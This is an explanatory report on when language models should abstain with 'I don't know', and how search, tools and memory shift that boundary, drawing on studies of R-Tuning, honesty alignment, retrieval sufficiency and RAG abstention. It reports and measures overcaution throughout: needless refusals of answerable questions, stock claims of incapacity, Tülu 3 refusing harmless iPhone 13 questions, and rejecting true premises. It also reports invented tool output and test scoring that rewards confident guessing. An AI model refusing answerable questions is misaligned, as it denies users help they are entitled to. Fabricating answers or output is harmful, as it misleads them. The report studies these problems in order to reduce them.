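# Keeping a language model's "I don't know" accurate after it gains search, tools or memory

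## When a model should say it does not know, and how tools change that

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, first to predict the next word and later to respond usefully to requests. The facts it can state without looking anything up come from its weights, the numerical parameters it acquires in training. Its knowledge has gaps because some facts appear in the training text thousands of times and others once or never. When a question falls in a gap, the model often gives a fluent, specific and wrong answer, called a hallucination. From 2023 on, researchers trained models to abstain in such cases, replying "I don't know" instead of guessing.

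Developers have also given models tools to search the web, run code, read documents that someone keeps up to date, or consult notes from earlier conversations. A model trained without a search engine may have learned to say "I don't know" when asked about last week's football results. Once it can search, it should look them up instead. But if it stops saying "I don't know" altogether, it will answer questions even when the search turned up nothing useful.

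*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces models that can decline to predict back to 1970, when Chow and Hellman studied such classifiers. The paper distinguishes inputs that a model handles badly no matter how much data it trains on from inputs unlike anything in its training data. A question about an event after the training data ends is roughly the second kind, and search should help most with such questions.

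### Abstention, ignorance and refusal on safety grounds

In this report, a model "knows" the answer to a question if it can reliably produce the right one, and is ignorant if it cannot. Abstention is a reply, which a model can give whether or not it knows the answer. An ignorant model that answers anyway gives a false answer, a term that also covers any definite answer to a question that has none. A model that abstains when it could have answered correctly in its present set-up makes a needless refusal, or over-refusal.

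Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer, and give three grounds for it: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. A query may be ambiguous or impossible for anyone to answer. The model may have too little confidence in its answer. Or the answer may be harmful, so the model declines even if it knows the answer. A model that gains a search engine should still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but it should often stop refusing questions it declined only for lack of knowledge. So "abstention" here covers only the first two grounds. Safety researchers use "over-refusal" differently, to mean the rejection of harmless requests that look dangerous.

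Some replies combine an abstention with a guess. Wen and colleagues count "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Under most scoring schemes, such a reply must count as either an abstention or an answer.

### What a model can answer, and with what

A model answers closed-book when it works from its weights alone, and open-book when it also has retrieved text or other tools. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system places documents in the model's input before the model answers, whether or not it needs them. A search agent decides when to search and what to search for, reads the results, and may search again.

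A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it answers reliably from those it does not. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, formally defines three nested boundaries. It treats a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs, one for each way of asking, and counts a pair as a success when the model gives the right answer a probability above some cut-off. Knowledge falls inside the "outward" boundary if every phrasing the testers tried succeeds. It falls inside the "parametric" boundary if at least one possible phrasing succeeds, because the weights then hold the fact even if some prompts do not produce the right answer. The "universal" boundary contains everything that humans know.

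None of the three boundaries accounts for tools. A user cares whether this model, with these tools, can answer today. With tools, the model can answer many of the questions that lie between the parametric and the universal boundary, though it may get a few inside the parametric boundary wrong when a tool returns misleading information. The set of questions it can answer also changes. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *BAPO*, a paper on training search agents, that such an agent's boundary emerges from its planning, the quality of what it retrieves, and its reasoning over several steps, so nobody can determine it by inspecting the weights.

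*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler scheme for RAG. It sorts questions into four cases by whether the model's weights hold the answer and whether the documents do. The model should abstain only when neither does. Refusal training on the weights alone cannot distinguish that case from the one where the documents supply what the weights lack. The boundaries between cases are also not sharp, because a model may get a question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Zhou and colleagues therefore grade questions from "highlyknown" down to "unknown" by repeated sampling, then decide how far down the scale a model should still answer.

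Questions that nobody can answer should be treated separately from questions that a model cannot answer with the tools at hand. Nobody can know next month's lottery numbers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that some questions remain unanswerable even with web search, such as those about unlisted birthdays. Whether a model should give yesterday's closing price of a share, however, depends on its tools. With only a calculator it should abstain, with a working search engine it should answer, and if the search engine times out it should abstain again.

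*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether tool-using agents decline the tasks they should. Each item pairs a task the agent should carry out with one it should decline, and the two differ in exactly one respect, either the request, the state of the environment or the set of tools. Two of the benchmark's eight reasons for declining concern the tools themselves. An agent can detect "insufficient tools" by reading the list of what it has, but it discovers "tool failure" only by making the call, so it can't settle whether to abstain just by reading the question. Many benchmarks miss this because, as *EARS* (2026) observes, they typically fix what counts as answerable within one task context, while in practice the limits of a particular system make requests unanswerable.

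A model trained to say "I don't know" when asked for next month's lottery numbers will still be right to say so whatever tools it gains, but the same answer about the current share price becomes wrong once the model can look the price up.

### When answering is worth the risk

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −c, and abstaining 0, and let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering then scores, on average,

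p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when p − c(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > c, or

**p > c / (1 + c).**

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer (c = 1), the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. At c = 3, its chance of being right must be above 75%, and at c = 9, above 90%.

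When a wrong answer carries no penalty (c = 0), the break-even probability is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Most tests of language models are scored this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps hallucination persist, because developers select models that score well. The paper adds that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a wrong guess still carries no penalty when a search finds nothing.

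The same rule takes several forms. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues sets the penalty for a mistake at t/(1 − t) for a threshold t. (Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that the preprint prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, whereas the formula gives 3.) Their 2026 article mostly scores mistakes 0 and abstentions t, which gives the same threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, score a right answer 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so answering scores p − τ on average. Dividing every score in the first scheme by 1 + c produces theirs, with τ = c/(1 + c). Moon credits the underlying rule to Chow (1970).

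The derivation does not depend on where p, the model's chance of being right, comes from. This chance is for the present set-up, with whatever the model has already read or computed. A model that can search can also do that first and then apply the rule. In this form, the rule includes no penalty for searching.

To follow this rule, according to Moon, a model must be able to abstain, must have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and must compare that estimate with the threshold. A model that abstains often may meet only the first requirement. Somebody also has to choose c. Kalai and colleagues remark in the 2026 article that making up what an acronym stands for does less damage than making up an elevator's capacity limit.

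### Measuring answers and confidence

Two simple measures describe what a model did. If it faces N questions, gets C right and abstains on A, then

accuracy = C / N, and precision = C / (N − A).

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, while precision is the share of its attempted answers that are correct. Guessing instead of abstaining can raise accuracy and never lowers it, and a model can reach 100% precision by answering one question it is sure of and declining the rest. Reports therefore need both measures, or a composite score that accounts for answering and abstaining. A model's average score is above zero only if its precision exceeds the decision rule's break-even probability.

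The decision itself depends on p, which nobody observes for a single question. What the model has is a confidence. It may state a percentage, or researchers may compute one from how often repeated attempts agree, or from the probability the model gives to "True" when they ask whether its answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between these figures and how often the answers are right: of the answers with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sort the M answers into bins by confidence, and let bin b hold n_b of them:

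ECE = Σ_b (n_b / M) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|.

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared gap for each answer, where p̂_i is the confidence and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not:

Brier = (1 / M) × Σ_i (p̂_i − y_i)².

Lower is better for both expected calibration error and the Brier score, but they measure different things. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right when forced to answer. If it gives every answer a confidence of 40%, its expected calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.24, but its confidence doesn't show which 60 questions it should decline. If it instead gives 100% to the 40 right answers and 0% to the others, both scores are zero. Terven and colleagues warn against reading a better Brier score as better calibration, because the Brier score also reflects how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones.

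### What a tool can change

If c = 1, break-even is 50%, so a model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly closed-book should abstain. If a search then finds the right page and raises that chance to 90%, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. A model that repeats its old "I don't know" gives up that 0.8.

A tool can also lower the chance that a model answers correctly. The survey of knowledge boundaries describes models that hold the right answer but lose it when the context contains false statements or irrelevant detail. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly without search, but the search returns a page about someone else with the same name and the chance falls to 30%. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, the expected score for answering falls from 0.6 to −0.4. Abstaining would then be better than answering with the page,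 but if the model can tell that the page is about the wrong person, it would do better still to ignore the page and answer from its weights.

The decision rule can fail when a tool changes the model's confidence but not its chance of being right. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right, searches, and finds a long page on the right subject that does not contain the answer. Its chance is still 30%, but its confidence rises to 80%, so under the rule it answers, at an average loss of 0.4. A failed look-up may also lower confidence below 50% on a question the model would have answered correctly 80% of the time. Following the threshold more strictly does not help in either case, because the model's confidence is wrong.

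### A worked example

Suppose a closed-book model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and, after careful refusal training, abstains on exactly the other 60. With a search engine, it could answer 75 correctly. These are 37 of the 60 it used to refuse and 38 of the 40 it already knew, because the search results mislead it on the other 2. The table compares what happens if the model keeps its old refusals, drops them all, or abstains on exactly the 25 questions it cannot answer with search.

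| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Precision | Total score, c = 1 | Total score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, refusing 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| Search, same 60 refusals | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38% | 95% | 36 | 32 |
| Search, no refusals | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 50 | 0 |
| Search, refusing the right 25 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75% | 100% | 75 | 75 |

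If the model keeps its old refusals, it does slightly worse with the search engine than without it. Its 60 refusals now include 37 of the 75 questions it could answer, a needless refusal rate of 49%, and 23 of the 25 it could not, a proper refusal rate of 92%, as Zhou and colleagues define these rates. Its precision is 95%, which gives little hint of a problem.

Dropping all refusals nearly doubles accuracy but produces 25 false answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer. The two policies differ only on the 60 questions the model used to refuse, of which it gets 37 right and 23 wrong with search. They tie when 37 = 23c, or c ≈ 1.6, and the model that never refuses scores higher when c is below that. At c = 3 it scores zero, the same as a model that abstains on everything, because its 75% precision equals the break-even probability.

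To reach the last row, the model has to answer 37 questions it used to refuse, keep refusing 23, and start refusing 2 it used to get right. Making it more or less willing to answer every question will not do this, because it has to refuse less on some questions and more on others. Some of the 23 may be unanswerable, and others may be answerable with a better search engine. Refusing the 2 is only second best, since a model that could tell when to ignore its search results would answer them from its weights and get 77 right in total.

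## 2023 to 2024: models learn to refuse from what their weights contain

Developers teach a model to respond to requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it a second time, much more briefly, on example requests with good replies. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) traced hallucination to this stage. If the example replies state facts that the weights lack, the model learns to produce an answer whether or not its weights contain one.

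Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) saw signs of this in *Alignment for Honesty*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, on the true answers to 8,000 trivia questions, about a quarter of which the model could hardly have known. They then tested it on 1,000 easy questions that it had written and answered correctly before the fine-tuning, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7%.

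Both groups responded by including example replies that admit not knowing the answer. They first had to find out which questions the model could not answer.

### Three rules for "known" and "unknown"

R-Tuning, published in November 2023, has the simplest rule. The researchers put each training question to the model once and compare its reply with the reference answer. The question counts as certain if the two match and uncertain if they don't. In the main version, every training example keeps the true answer, followed by a prompt asking whether the model answered accurately "based on your internal knowledge", and then "I am sure" for certain questions or "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answer to every uncertain question with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown".

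Another variant, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without checking the model's replies against reference answers. It asks each question ten times and computes the entropy of the replies,

u = −Σ_j p(a_j | q) ln p(a_j | q),

where p(a_j | q) is the share of the ten replies that gave answer a_j. Ten identical replies give u = 0, and ten different ones give ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest entropy count as uncertain. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times therefore counts as certain.

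R-Tuning-R raised precision a good deal but made overall accuracy much lower. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA-13B fine-tuned with R-Tuning-R answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right, or 38% of all questions. The same model fine-tuned on all the true answers attempted every question and got 67% right.

We can also estimate needless refusals from the published figures. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% of the ParaRel questions correctly. Its R-Tuned copy answered only 44% of the questions, and the original model had got 78.5% of those right, or 34.5% of the whole set. The copy therefore refused the other 7% of the set that the original had got right, which is about one in six of the original's correct answers. On subject areas left out of the training data, the same calculation gives two in five.

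Yang and colleagues published their method in December 2023. They sampled ten replies from the model to each question and called the share that were correct the expected accuracy. In their basic version, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten replies was correct. They then trained the model to answer each known question with one of its own correct replies, and to answer the rest with "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." They used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia.

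They reported two scores. Prudence was roughly the share of questions the model couldn't answer that it declined. Over-conservativeness was the share of questions the original model got right that the trained one declined. Simply telling Llama-2-Chat-13B that it could decline gave 34% prudence and 12.5% over-conservativeness. The basic training gave 48% and 10%. Another version trained on all ten replies to each question, with refusals in place of the wrong ones, so a question the model got right nine times out of ten supplied nine answers and one refusal. This raised prudence to 68%, but also raised over-conservativeness to 16%.

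Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also sampled ten replies to TriviaQA questions, but counted a question as known only if all ten were right. They trained the model to reply to every other question by saying that it was "beyond the scope of my knowledge" and that the model was unsure of the answer. After training, Llama-2-7b-chat either answered a known question correctly or declined an unknown one on up to 79% of test questions. Declining a question that the model gets right nine times in ten counts as correct under this scoring, so the result is not comparable with the scores of Yang and colleagues.

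Fine-tuning on these labels made the model refuse too often. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to reduce this problem. The method trains a model on pairs of replies, with one marked as better. They marked the correct answer as better than a refusal for known questions, and a refusal as better than the model's wrong answer for unknown ones.

The three rules can label the same question differently. The table gives the chance that each rule labels a question "known" if each of the model's replies is independently right with probability p.

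| p | Zhang and colleagues: one reply, right | Yang and colleagues: at least 1 of 10 right | Cheng and colleagues: all 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | about 100% | 35% |

Each rule implies a penalty for wrong answers. A threshold of 0.1 is the break-even probability when the penalty for a wrong answer is a ninth of the reward for a right one. Declining questions that a model gets right nine times in ten makes sense only if the penalty is more than nine times the reward. Yang and colleagues found that raising their threshold made the model more reliable and more conservative. Cheng and colleagues trained one version on several thresholds at once and stated the desired threshold in the prompt, so that an operator could change the model's caution without retraining it.

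### A label for one model in one set-up

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) formally defines what such sampling estimates. A model's capability on a question q is the probability that it answers correctly, given its weights θ and decoding policy π (the procedure for choosing each next word). The share of correct replies among k samples approximates this probability. If θ or π changes, the right label may change too. Yang and colleagues accordingly note that their training data differ between base models.

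The definition also depends on the input. A retrieved document leaves θ and π unchanged but changes what the model reads, which suggests that a label made without the document no longer applies. Three of R-Tuning's datasets supply a passage with each question, so "certain" there meant that the model could answer when given the passage, even though the prompt asked about "internal knowledge". Zhou and colleagues later tested R-Tuning on models that receive retrieved documents.

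*Alignment for Honesty* includes a test set of 1,000 questions of the form "Who wrote the paper '...'?", all about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have seen. The best of the trained models declined 87% of them, which is the right behaviour when the model can't look anything up. But a search engine can easily find who wrote a paper from its title, so most of those refusals would be needless if the model kept this behaviour after gaining search.

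The wording of the refusals may matter too. R-Tuning-R uses 16 stock phrases, including "It is impossible to know" and "There is no public information available." The architect Hippolyte Le Bas died in Paris, but when asked where he died, the trained model replied that it was impossible to know. The training label recorded only that one model had failed to answer, while the phrase means that nobody can. A model that has learned to treat these two cases alike would probably be less likely to search, though R-Tuning did not test this. Cheng and colleagues used the reply "beyond the scope of my knowledge", which leaves open the possibility that the answer could be looked up.

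### Stock statements of incapacity

Models also learn refusals that nobody based on what the models know. Public fine-tuning datasets contain many replies in which an assistant says it cannot do something. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,650 refusals from such datasets and sorted them into 16 categories. The main division is between requests the model should not comply with, for instance for legal or privacy reasons, and requests it cannot comply with.

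The table lists seven of the "cannot" categories. The last column is an inference from the definitions and not part of the taxonomy.

| Category | Example | What could make the refusal needless |
|---|---|---|
| Modalities | Generating an image, or calling a service the model has no connection to | A tool for that task |
| Skills | Working out a complex mathematical expression | Running code |
| Knowledge cutoff | A political event after the training data ends | Web search |
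| Training data limits | An obscure historical fact held in a national archive | Search, if the archive is online |
| Missing context | Fixing a program that the user did not include | Access to the user's files or earlier conversations |
| Unknown information | Whether some future event will happen | Nothing, until it happens |
| Invalid premise | A question that contradicts itself | Nothing |

More than half of the collected refusals came from one dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of users' conversations with a range of chatbots. A model fine-tuned on such conversations would learn to repeat other chatbots' claims about their own abilities. Those claims may have been true of a chatbot with no tools, but they don't describe the tools the new model will have.

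Sorting these refusals by reason is hard even for people. When four annotators independently labelled 501 of them, they agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. The sample deliberately included unusual examples, which probably increased disagreement. But von Recum and colleagues also report that many refusals give no clear reason, and that annotators often confused the different categories for missing information. A refusal that says only "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether a search engine would remove the obstacle.

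*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that such statements can discourage later use. The researchers analysed 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024, which 36 undergraduates had donated from their ChatGPT histories. Replies in which ChatGPT declined before attempting the task, categorised as "Stated Limitations", were associated with at least as large a drop in later use as outright errors. Apologies after a failed exchange, by contrast, were the strongest predictor that a student would use ChatGPT more. The researchers' explanation is that a student can work with ChatGPT to repair a wrong answer but not a refusal.

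With 36 students and no experiment, the study cannot show that the refusals drove anyone away. Nor does later use measure whether declining was right, since a student may prefer a wrong answer that looks helpful. It does cast doubt on scoring every abstention as 0. If abstaining costs a and a wrong answer costs c, answering is better when p − c(1 − p) > −a, or

p > (c − a) / (1 + c).

If a user dislikes a refusal as much as a wrong answer, then a = c and the break-even probability falls to zero. A developer who tracks only how often users return would then have a reason to train the model not to refuse, even when refusing is correct.

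### What a model learns from examples of refusal

R-Tuning and its successors aimed to teach a model to decide whether to answer based on its own confidence. A model could instead learn a cruder rule, such as declining certain topics or forms of question.

The results of Yang and colleagues give some support to both views. Their ten-reply version had a prudence score of 65% on open-ended questions from a different source, close to its 68% on TriviaQA, so it had not just memorised a type of trivia. But its prudence fell to 10% on multiple-choice questions. Adding 284 multiple-choice questions to the training data raised that to 79%, but also raised over-conservativeness from 4% to 45%. A model that had learned a general rule about its own confidence should not have changed so much after so few examples in a new format.

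Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that Tülu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, had released all of its training data. The researchers searched the fine-tuning data for the phone's name and found several examples of an assistant declining to give technical details about it. The examples were apparently meant to teach the model not to reveal confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13 instead. The phone came out in 2021, and the underlying model's training data run to December 2023, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the refusals.

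The iPhone case rests on a keyword search, but the same researchers tested a similar habit by experiment. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also rejected true premises in questions of that form, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers then trained models with different numbers of these examples. The models rejected true premises less often when the researchers removed the examples or added questions with true premises and ordinary answers. In every case the models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

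Later training does not reliably remove such habits. In Tülu 3, preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened the habits that Murray and colleagues tracked, but generally did not remove them. Some of these habits involved tools. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 65% of the replies use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, although Tülu 3 cannot run it. Many of the dataset's questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often, sometimes with invented output, and its accuracy fell.

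Murray and colleagues found that placing earlier exchanges before an invention question made the model less likely to reject a true premise, even when those exchanges were unrelated or were examples of the unwanted rejection itself. By analogy, retrieved text might weaken a model's habit of refusing merely by making the input look less like the training examples. Even irrelevant text could then reduce correct refusals along with needless ones. But the experiment used example conversations instead of retrieved pages, and it measured the rejection of premises, not "I don't know" answers.

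In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its replies by identifying "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that the model declines to answer by default. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a default refusal circuit treats whatever the user asks about as unfamiliar, and features for known names, such as Michael Jordan, inhibit that circuit. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact the user wants. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also reports that the model sometimes overrides the refusal incorrectly.

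A pathway like this responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer. The published examples concern answers from the weights, so the following cases, in which the model has a document, are inferences. The model might decline to give an obscure chemist's date of birth, even when the page in front of it contains the date, because her name is still unfamiliar. If the page omits the date but repeats her name twenty times, the name could become familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model might then invent a date.

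## 2024 to 2025: retrieved documents cause both false answers and needless refusals

The refusal training of 2023 and early 2024 mostly depended on what a model could answer from its weights. In a RAG system, the retrieved text may contain the answer, nothing useful, or something misleading. When the system gives a wrong answer, either the search failed to supply the facts or the model failed to use them. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to tell these failures apart.

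### When a text is sufficient

A retrieved text is sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. That answer does not have to be true. A page that gives the wrong birthplace for a chemist is still sufficient for a question about her birthplace, so anyone can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. A text is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

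The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. They chose hard cases, in which an insufficient text often named the person or thing the question was about. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, the definition and one worked example, and its labels matched theirs in 93% of cases. Labelling each text by whether it contained the reference answer matched their labels in only 81% of cases, and a working system has no reference answer to check against.

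Gemini, used as an automatic rater, sorted the questions in three benchmarks by whether the accompanying text was sufficient to answer them. The text was sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, which pairs time-sensitive questions with hand-picked web pages, but for only about 45% in HotpotQA and Musique, whose questions often require facts from several passages.

### How models respond to enough text and to too little

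The table shows how four models responded to the 115 hand-labelled questions, of which 63 had sufficient text and 52 did not.

| Model | Sufficient text: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient text: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
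| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

Even when the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the questions, three of the four models answered at least 13% of them wrongly, so better search alone would not remove false answers.

When the text was insufficient, the models abstained on half the questions or somewhat more, and most of them did badly on the rest. Gemini's precision was 19%, below the 50% needed to break even at c = 1. GPT-4o's precision was 60%, based on only 20 attempted answers, so its attempts were worth making at c = 1 but not at c = 3.

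Joren and colleagues also compared how often models abstained with and without retrieved text. Adding the text lowered the rate from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that text of any kind makes a model more confident. But a lower abstention rate isn't enough to show this, because retrieval is supposed to turn some abstentions into answers.

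Without retrieved text, Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 7% of Musique questions correctly, abstained on 30% and got 64% wrong. With retrieved text, it answered 29% correctly, abstained on 12% and got 59% wrong. Retrieval helped on balance, since wrong answers fell slightly even though the model abstained less, but it still got most questions wrong.

### Insufficient text is not enough reason to abstain

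Making a system abstain whenever the rater marks the text as insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the three benchmarks, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude correctly answered between a third and three-fifths of the questions whose text was insufficient. The benchmark questions depended less on the text than the 115 hard cases did. Sometimes the answer was in the model's weights. In other cases the model combined a fact from the text with one from its weights, or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

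In Musique, 55% of the questions came with text that was insufficient to answer them, and GPT-4o still answered 61% of those correctly. Always abstaining on them would have lost correct answers to about 34% of all the questions.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's label with the model's own confidence, using a simple statistical model called logistic regression. It estimates the chance that an answer is wrong as

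P(wrong) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × sufficient), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the weights β are fitted to past answers. The system abstains when the estimated chance of error is too high. For open models, the researchers measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and repeatedly asking the model whether they were correct. They asked proprietary models for a probability directly, because so many requests would cost too much. They also used a smaller and cheaper rater than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

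Adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised precision by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma in the better cases, compared with using confidence alone at the same share of questions answered. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was surest of. On Musique, where Gemma got few questions right, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero and there was no gain. The method doesn't change the language model, and an operator can make the system more or less cautious by moving the threshold.

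Training the model to abstain worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved text. In one version, they replaced the true answer with "I don't know" for 400 questions whose text was insufficient. On HotpotQA, the model's abstentions then fell from 9% to 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 44% to 57%.

The mix of training examples may explain this. The HotpotQA examples came from a set in which only 44% of questions had enough text to answer them. About 1,100 of the 2,000 examples probably lacked enough text, and about 700 of those still had a definite answer as the target. The training data therefore probably included more examples of answering without enough text than of abstaining. The labels also didn't depend on whether the model's weights held the answer.

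### Irrelevant passages and questions the model knows

Zhou and colleagues separately varied the knowledge in the model's weights and the information in the documents. They first asked each question without documents, sampled 16 replies, and used them to sort the questions into four grades, from best to least known. They counted questions in the top two grades as ones the model should answer and the rest as ones it should refuse. They then asked the same questions with sets of passages. Relevant passages contained the answer, while irrelevant ones resembled the question in wording and meaning but did not help answer it.

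The study tested Qwen models on Chinese questions and LLaMA models on English ones. Without passages, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, refused none of the questions it should have answered. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5% of them. When one of the ten passages was relevant, these needless refusals disappeared.

The irrelevant passages also caused false answers. Of the questions Qwen should have known, it answered 22% incorrectly without passages and 50% incorrectly with ten irrelevant ones. With those ten passages, it also refused so many questions that it answered fewer than one in five correctly.

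R-Tuning trains a model to refuse questions it could not answer in an earlier test. When the model was given ten irrelevant passages, this training raised needless refusals to 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues count these refusals as needless because the model could answer the same questions without passages. But wrong answers to those questions fell from 50% to 18%, while the share answered correctly stayed below one in five, so most of the added refusals replaced false answers, which was an improvement.

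The passages also affected the models' confidence, which the researchers measured by how many of the 16 replies agreed with the most common answer, leaving out refusals. On a set of English questions, the Brier score of this measure was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant. With only irrelevant passages, the models were strongly overconfident. Adding relevant passages beyond the first did not reliably improve calibration, and adding ten more irrelevant ones made little difference.

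### Training with passages in the input

R-Tuning's examples in this experiment contained no passages. Zhou and colleagues compared it with in-context fine-tuning, which puts passages into the training examples. They trained four versions on the same questions:

- The first saw only irrelevant passages. Its target was the true answer if the weights held it and "I don't know" if they did not.
- The second saw only relevant passages, and its target was always the true answer.
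- The third saw relevant and irrelevant passages together, and its target was also always the true answer.
- The fourth trained on the examples of the first and third versions combined.

The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B. Needless refusals are a share of the questions the model should answer, and accuracy is the number of correct answers as a share of all questions. The score is the total per 100 questions at c = 1. The accuracies and scores are calculated from the published refusal rates and precision.

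| Training | Needless refusals, ten irrelevant passages | Accuracy | Score | Accuracy, one relevant passage in ten | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 11% | −42 | 86% | 73 |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 8% | −12 | 79% | 66 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 27.0% | 33% | 9 | 64% | 52 |
| Relevant passages only | 0% | 40% | −20 | 83% | 65 |
| Both together | 0% | 43% | −14 | 82% | 64 |
| Combined examples | 2.0% | 41% | −12 | 83% | 65 |

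When all ten passages were irrelevant, only the version trained on irrelevant passages scored above zero. It had learned to answer from its weights and to refuse when it couldn't. The second and third versions answered more questions correctly, but they never refused, so they also gave many more false answers.

When one of the passages held the answer, the untrained model did better than every trained one. The version trained only on irrelevant passages did worst, refusing 23% of all questions. None of its training examples contained a useful passage, so nothing in its training taught it to look for one.

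The published results understate this loss. Zhou and colleagues did not redo the "should answer" labels when they added a relevant passage, so if the weights lacked an answer, refusing still counted as correct even when the answer was in the input. Their overall accuracy, which counts both right answers and proper refusals, is 78.7% for this version and 86.3% for the untrained model, a gap of about 8 points. If only right answers count, the gap is 22 points. The researchers advise caution in reading the refusal scores for this set-up.

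### Comparing uncertainty with and without passages

None of these versions did best both with and without a relevant passage. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a rule that the system applies after the model has produced its answers. It measures the model's uncertainty twice, once with the passages and once without, and takes the difference:

ΔU = U_with − U_without.

The first stage uses U_without and ΔU to judge whether the model has the answer. If U_without is low, the answer is probably in the model's weights, and the system can ignore the passages. ΔU, the change in uncertainty when the passages are added, helps indicate whether they supplied something useful. The second stage applies only to questions the first stage classes as unknown, and refuses those whose uncertainty is above another threshold. The researchers chose all the thresholds by trying many values on separate questions.

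In tests that each used ten irrelevant passages, replacing a single uncertainty threshold with this rule improved results for both versions of the model. For the version trained on irrelevant passages, overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 72.9%, needless refusals fell from 46.2% to 17.6%, and wrong answers to questions it should have known fell from 9.8% to 5.9%. For the model without that training, overall accuracy rose from 43.7% to 52.3% and needless refusals fell from 77.0% to 28.2%.

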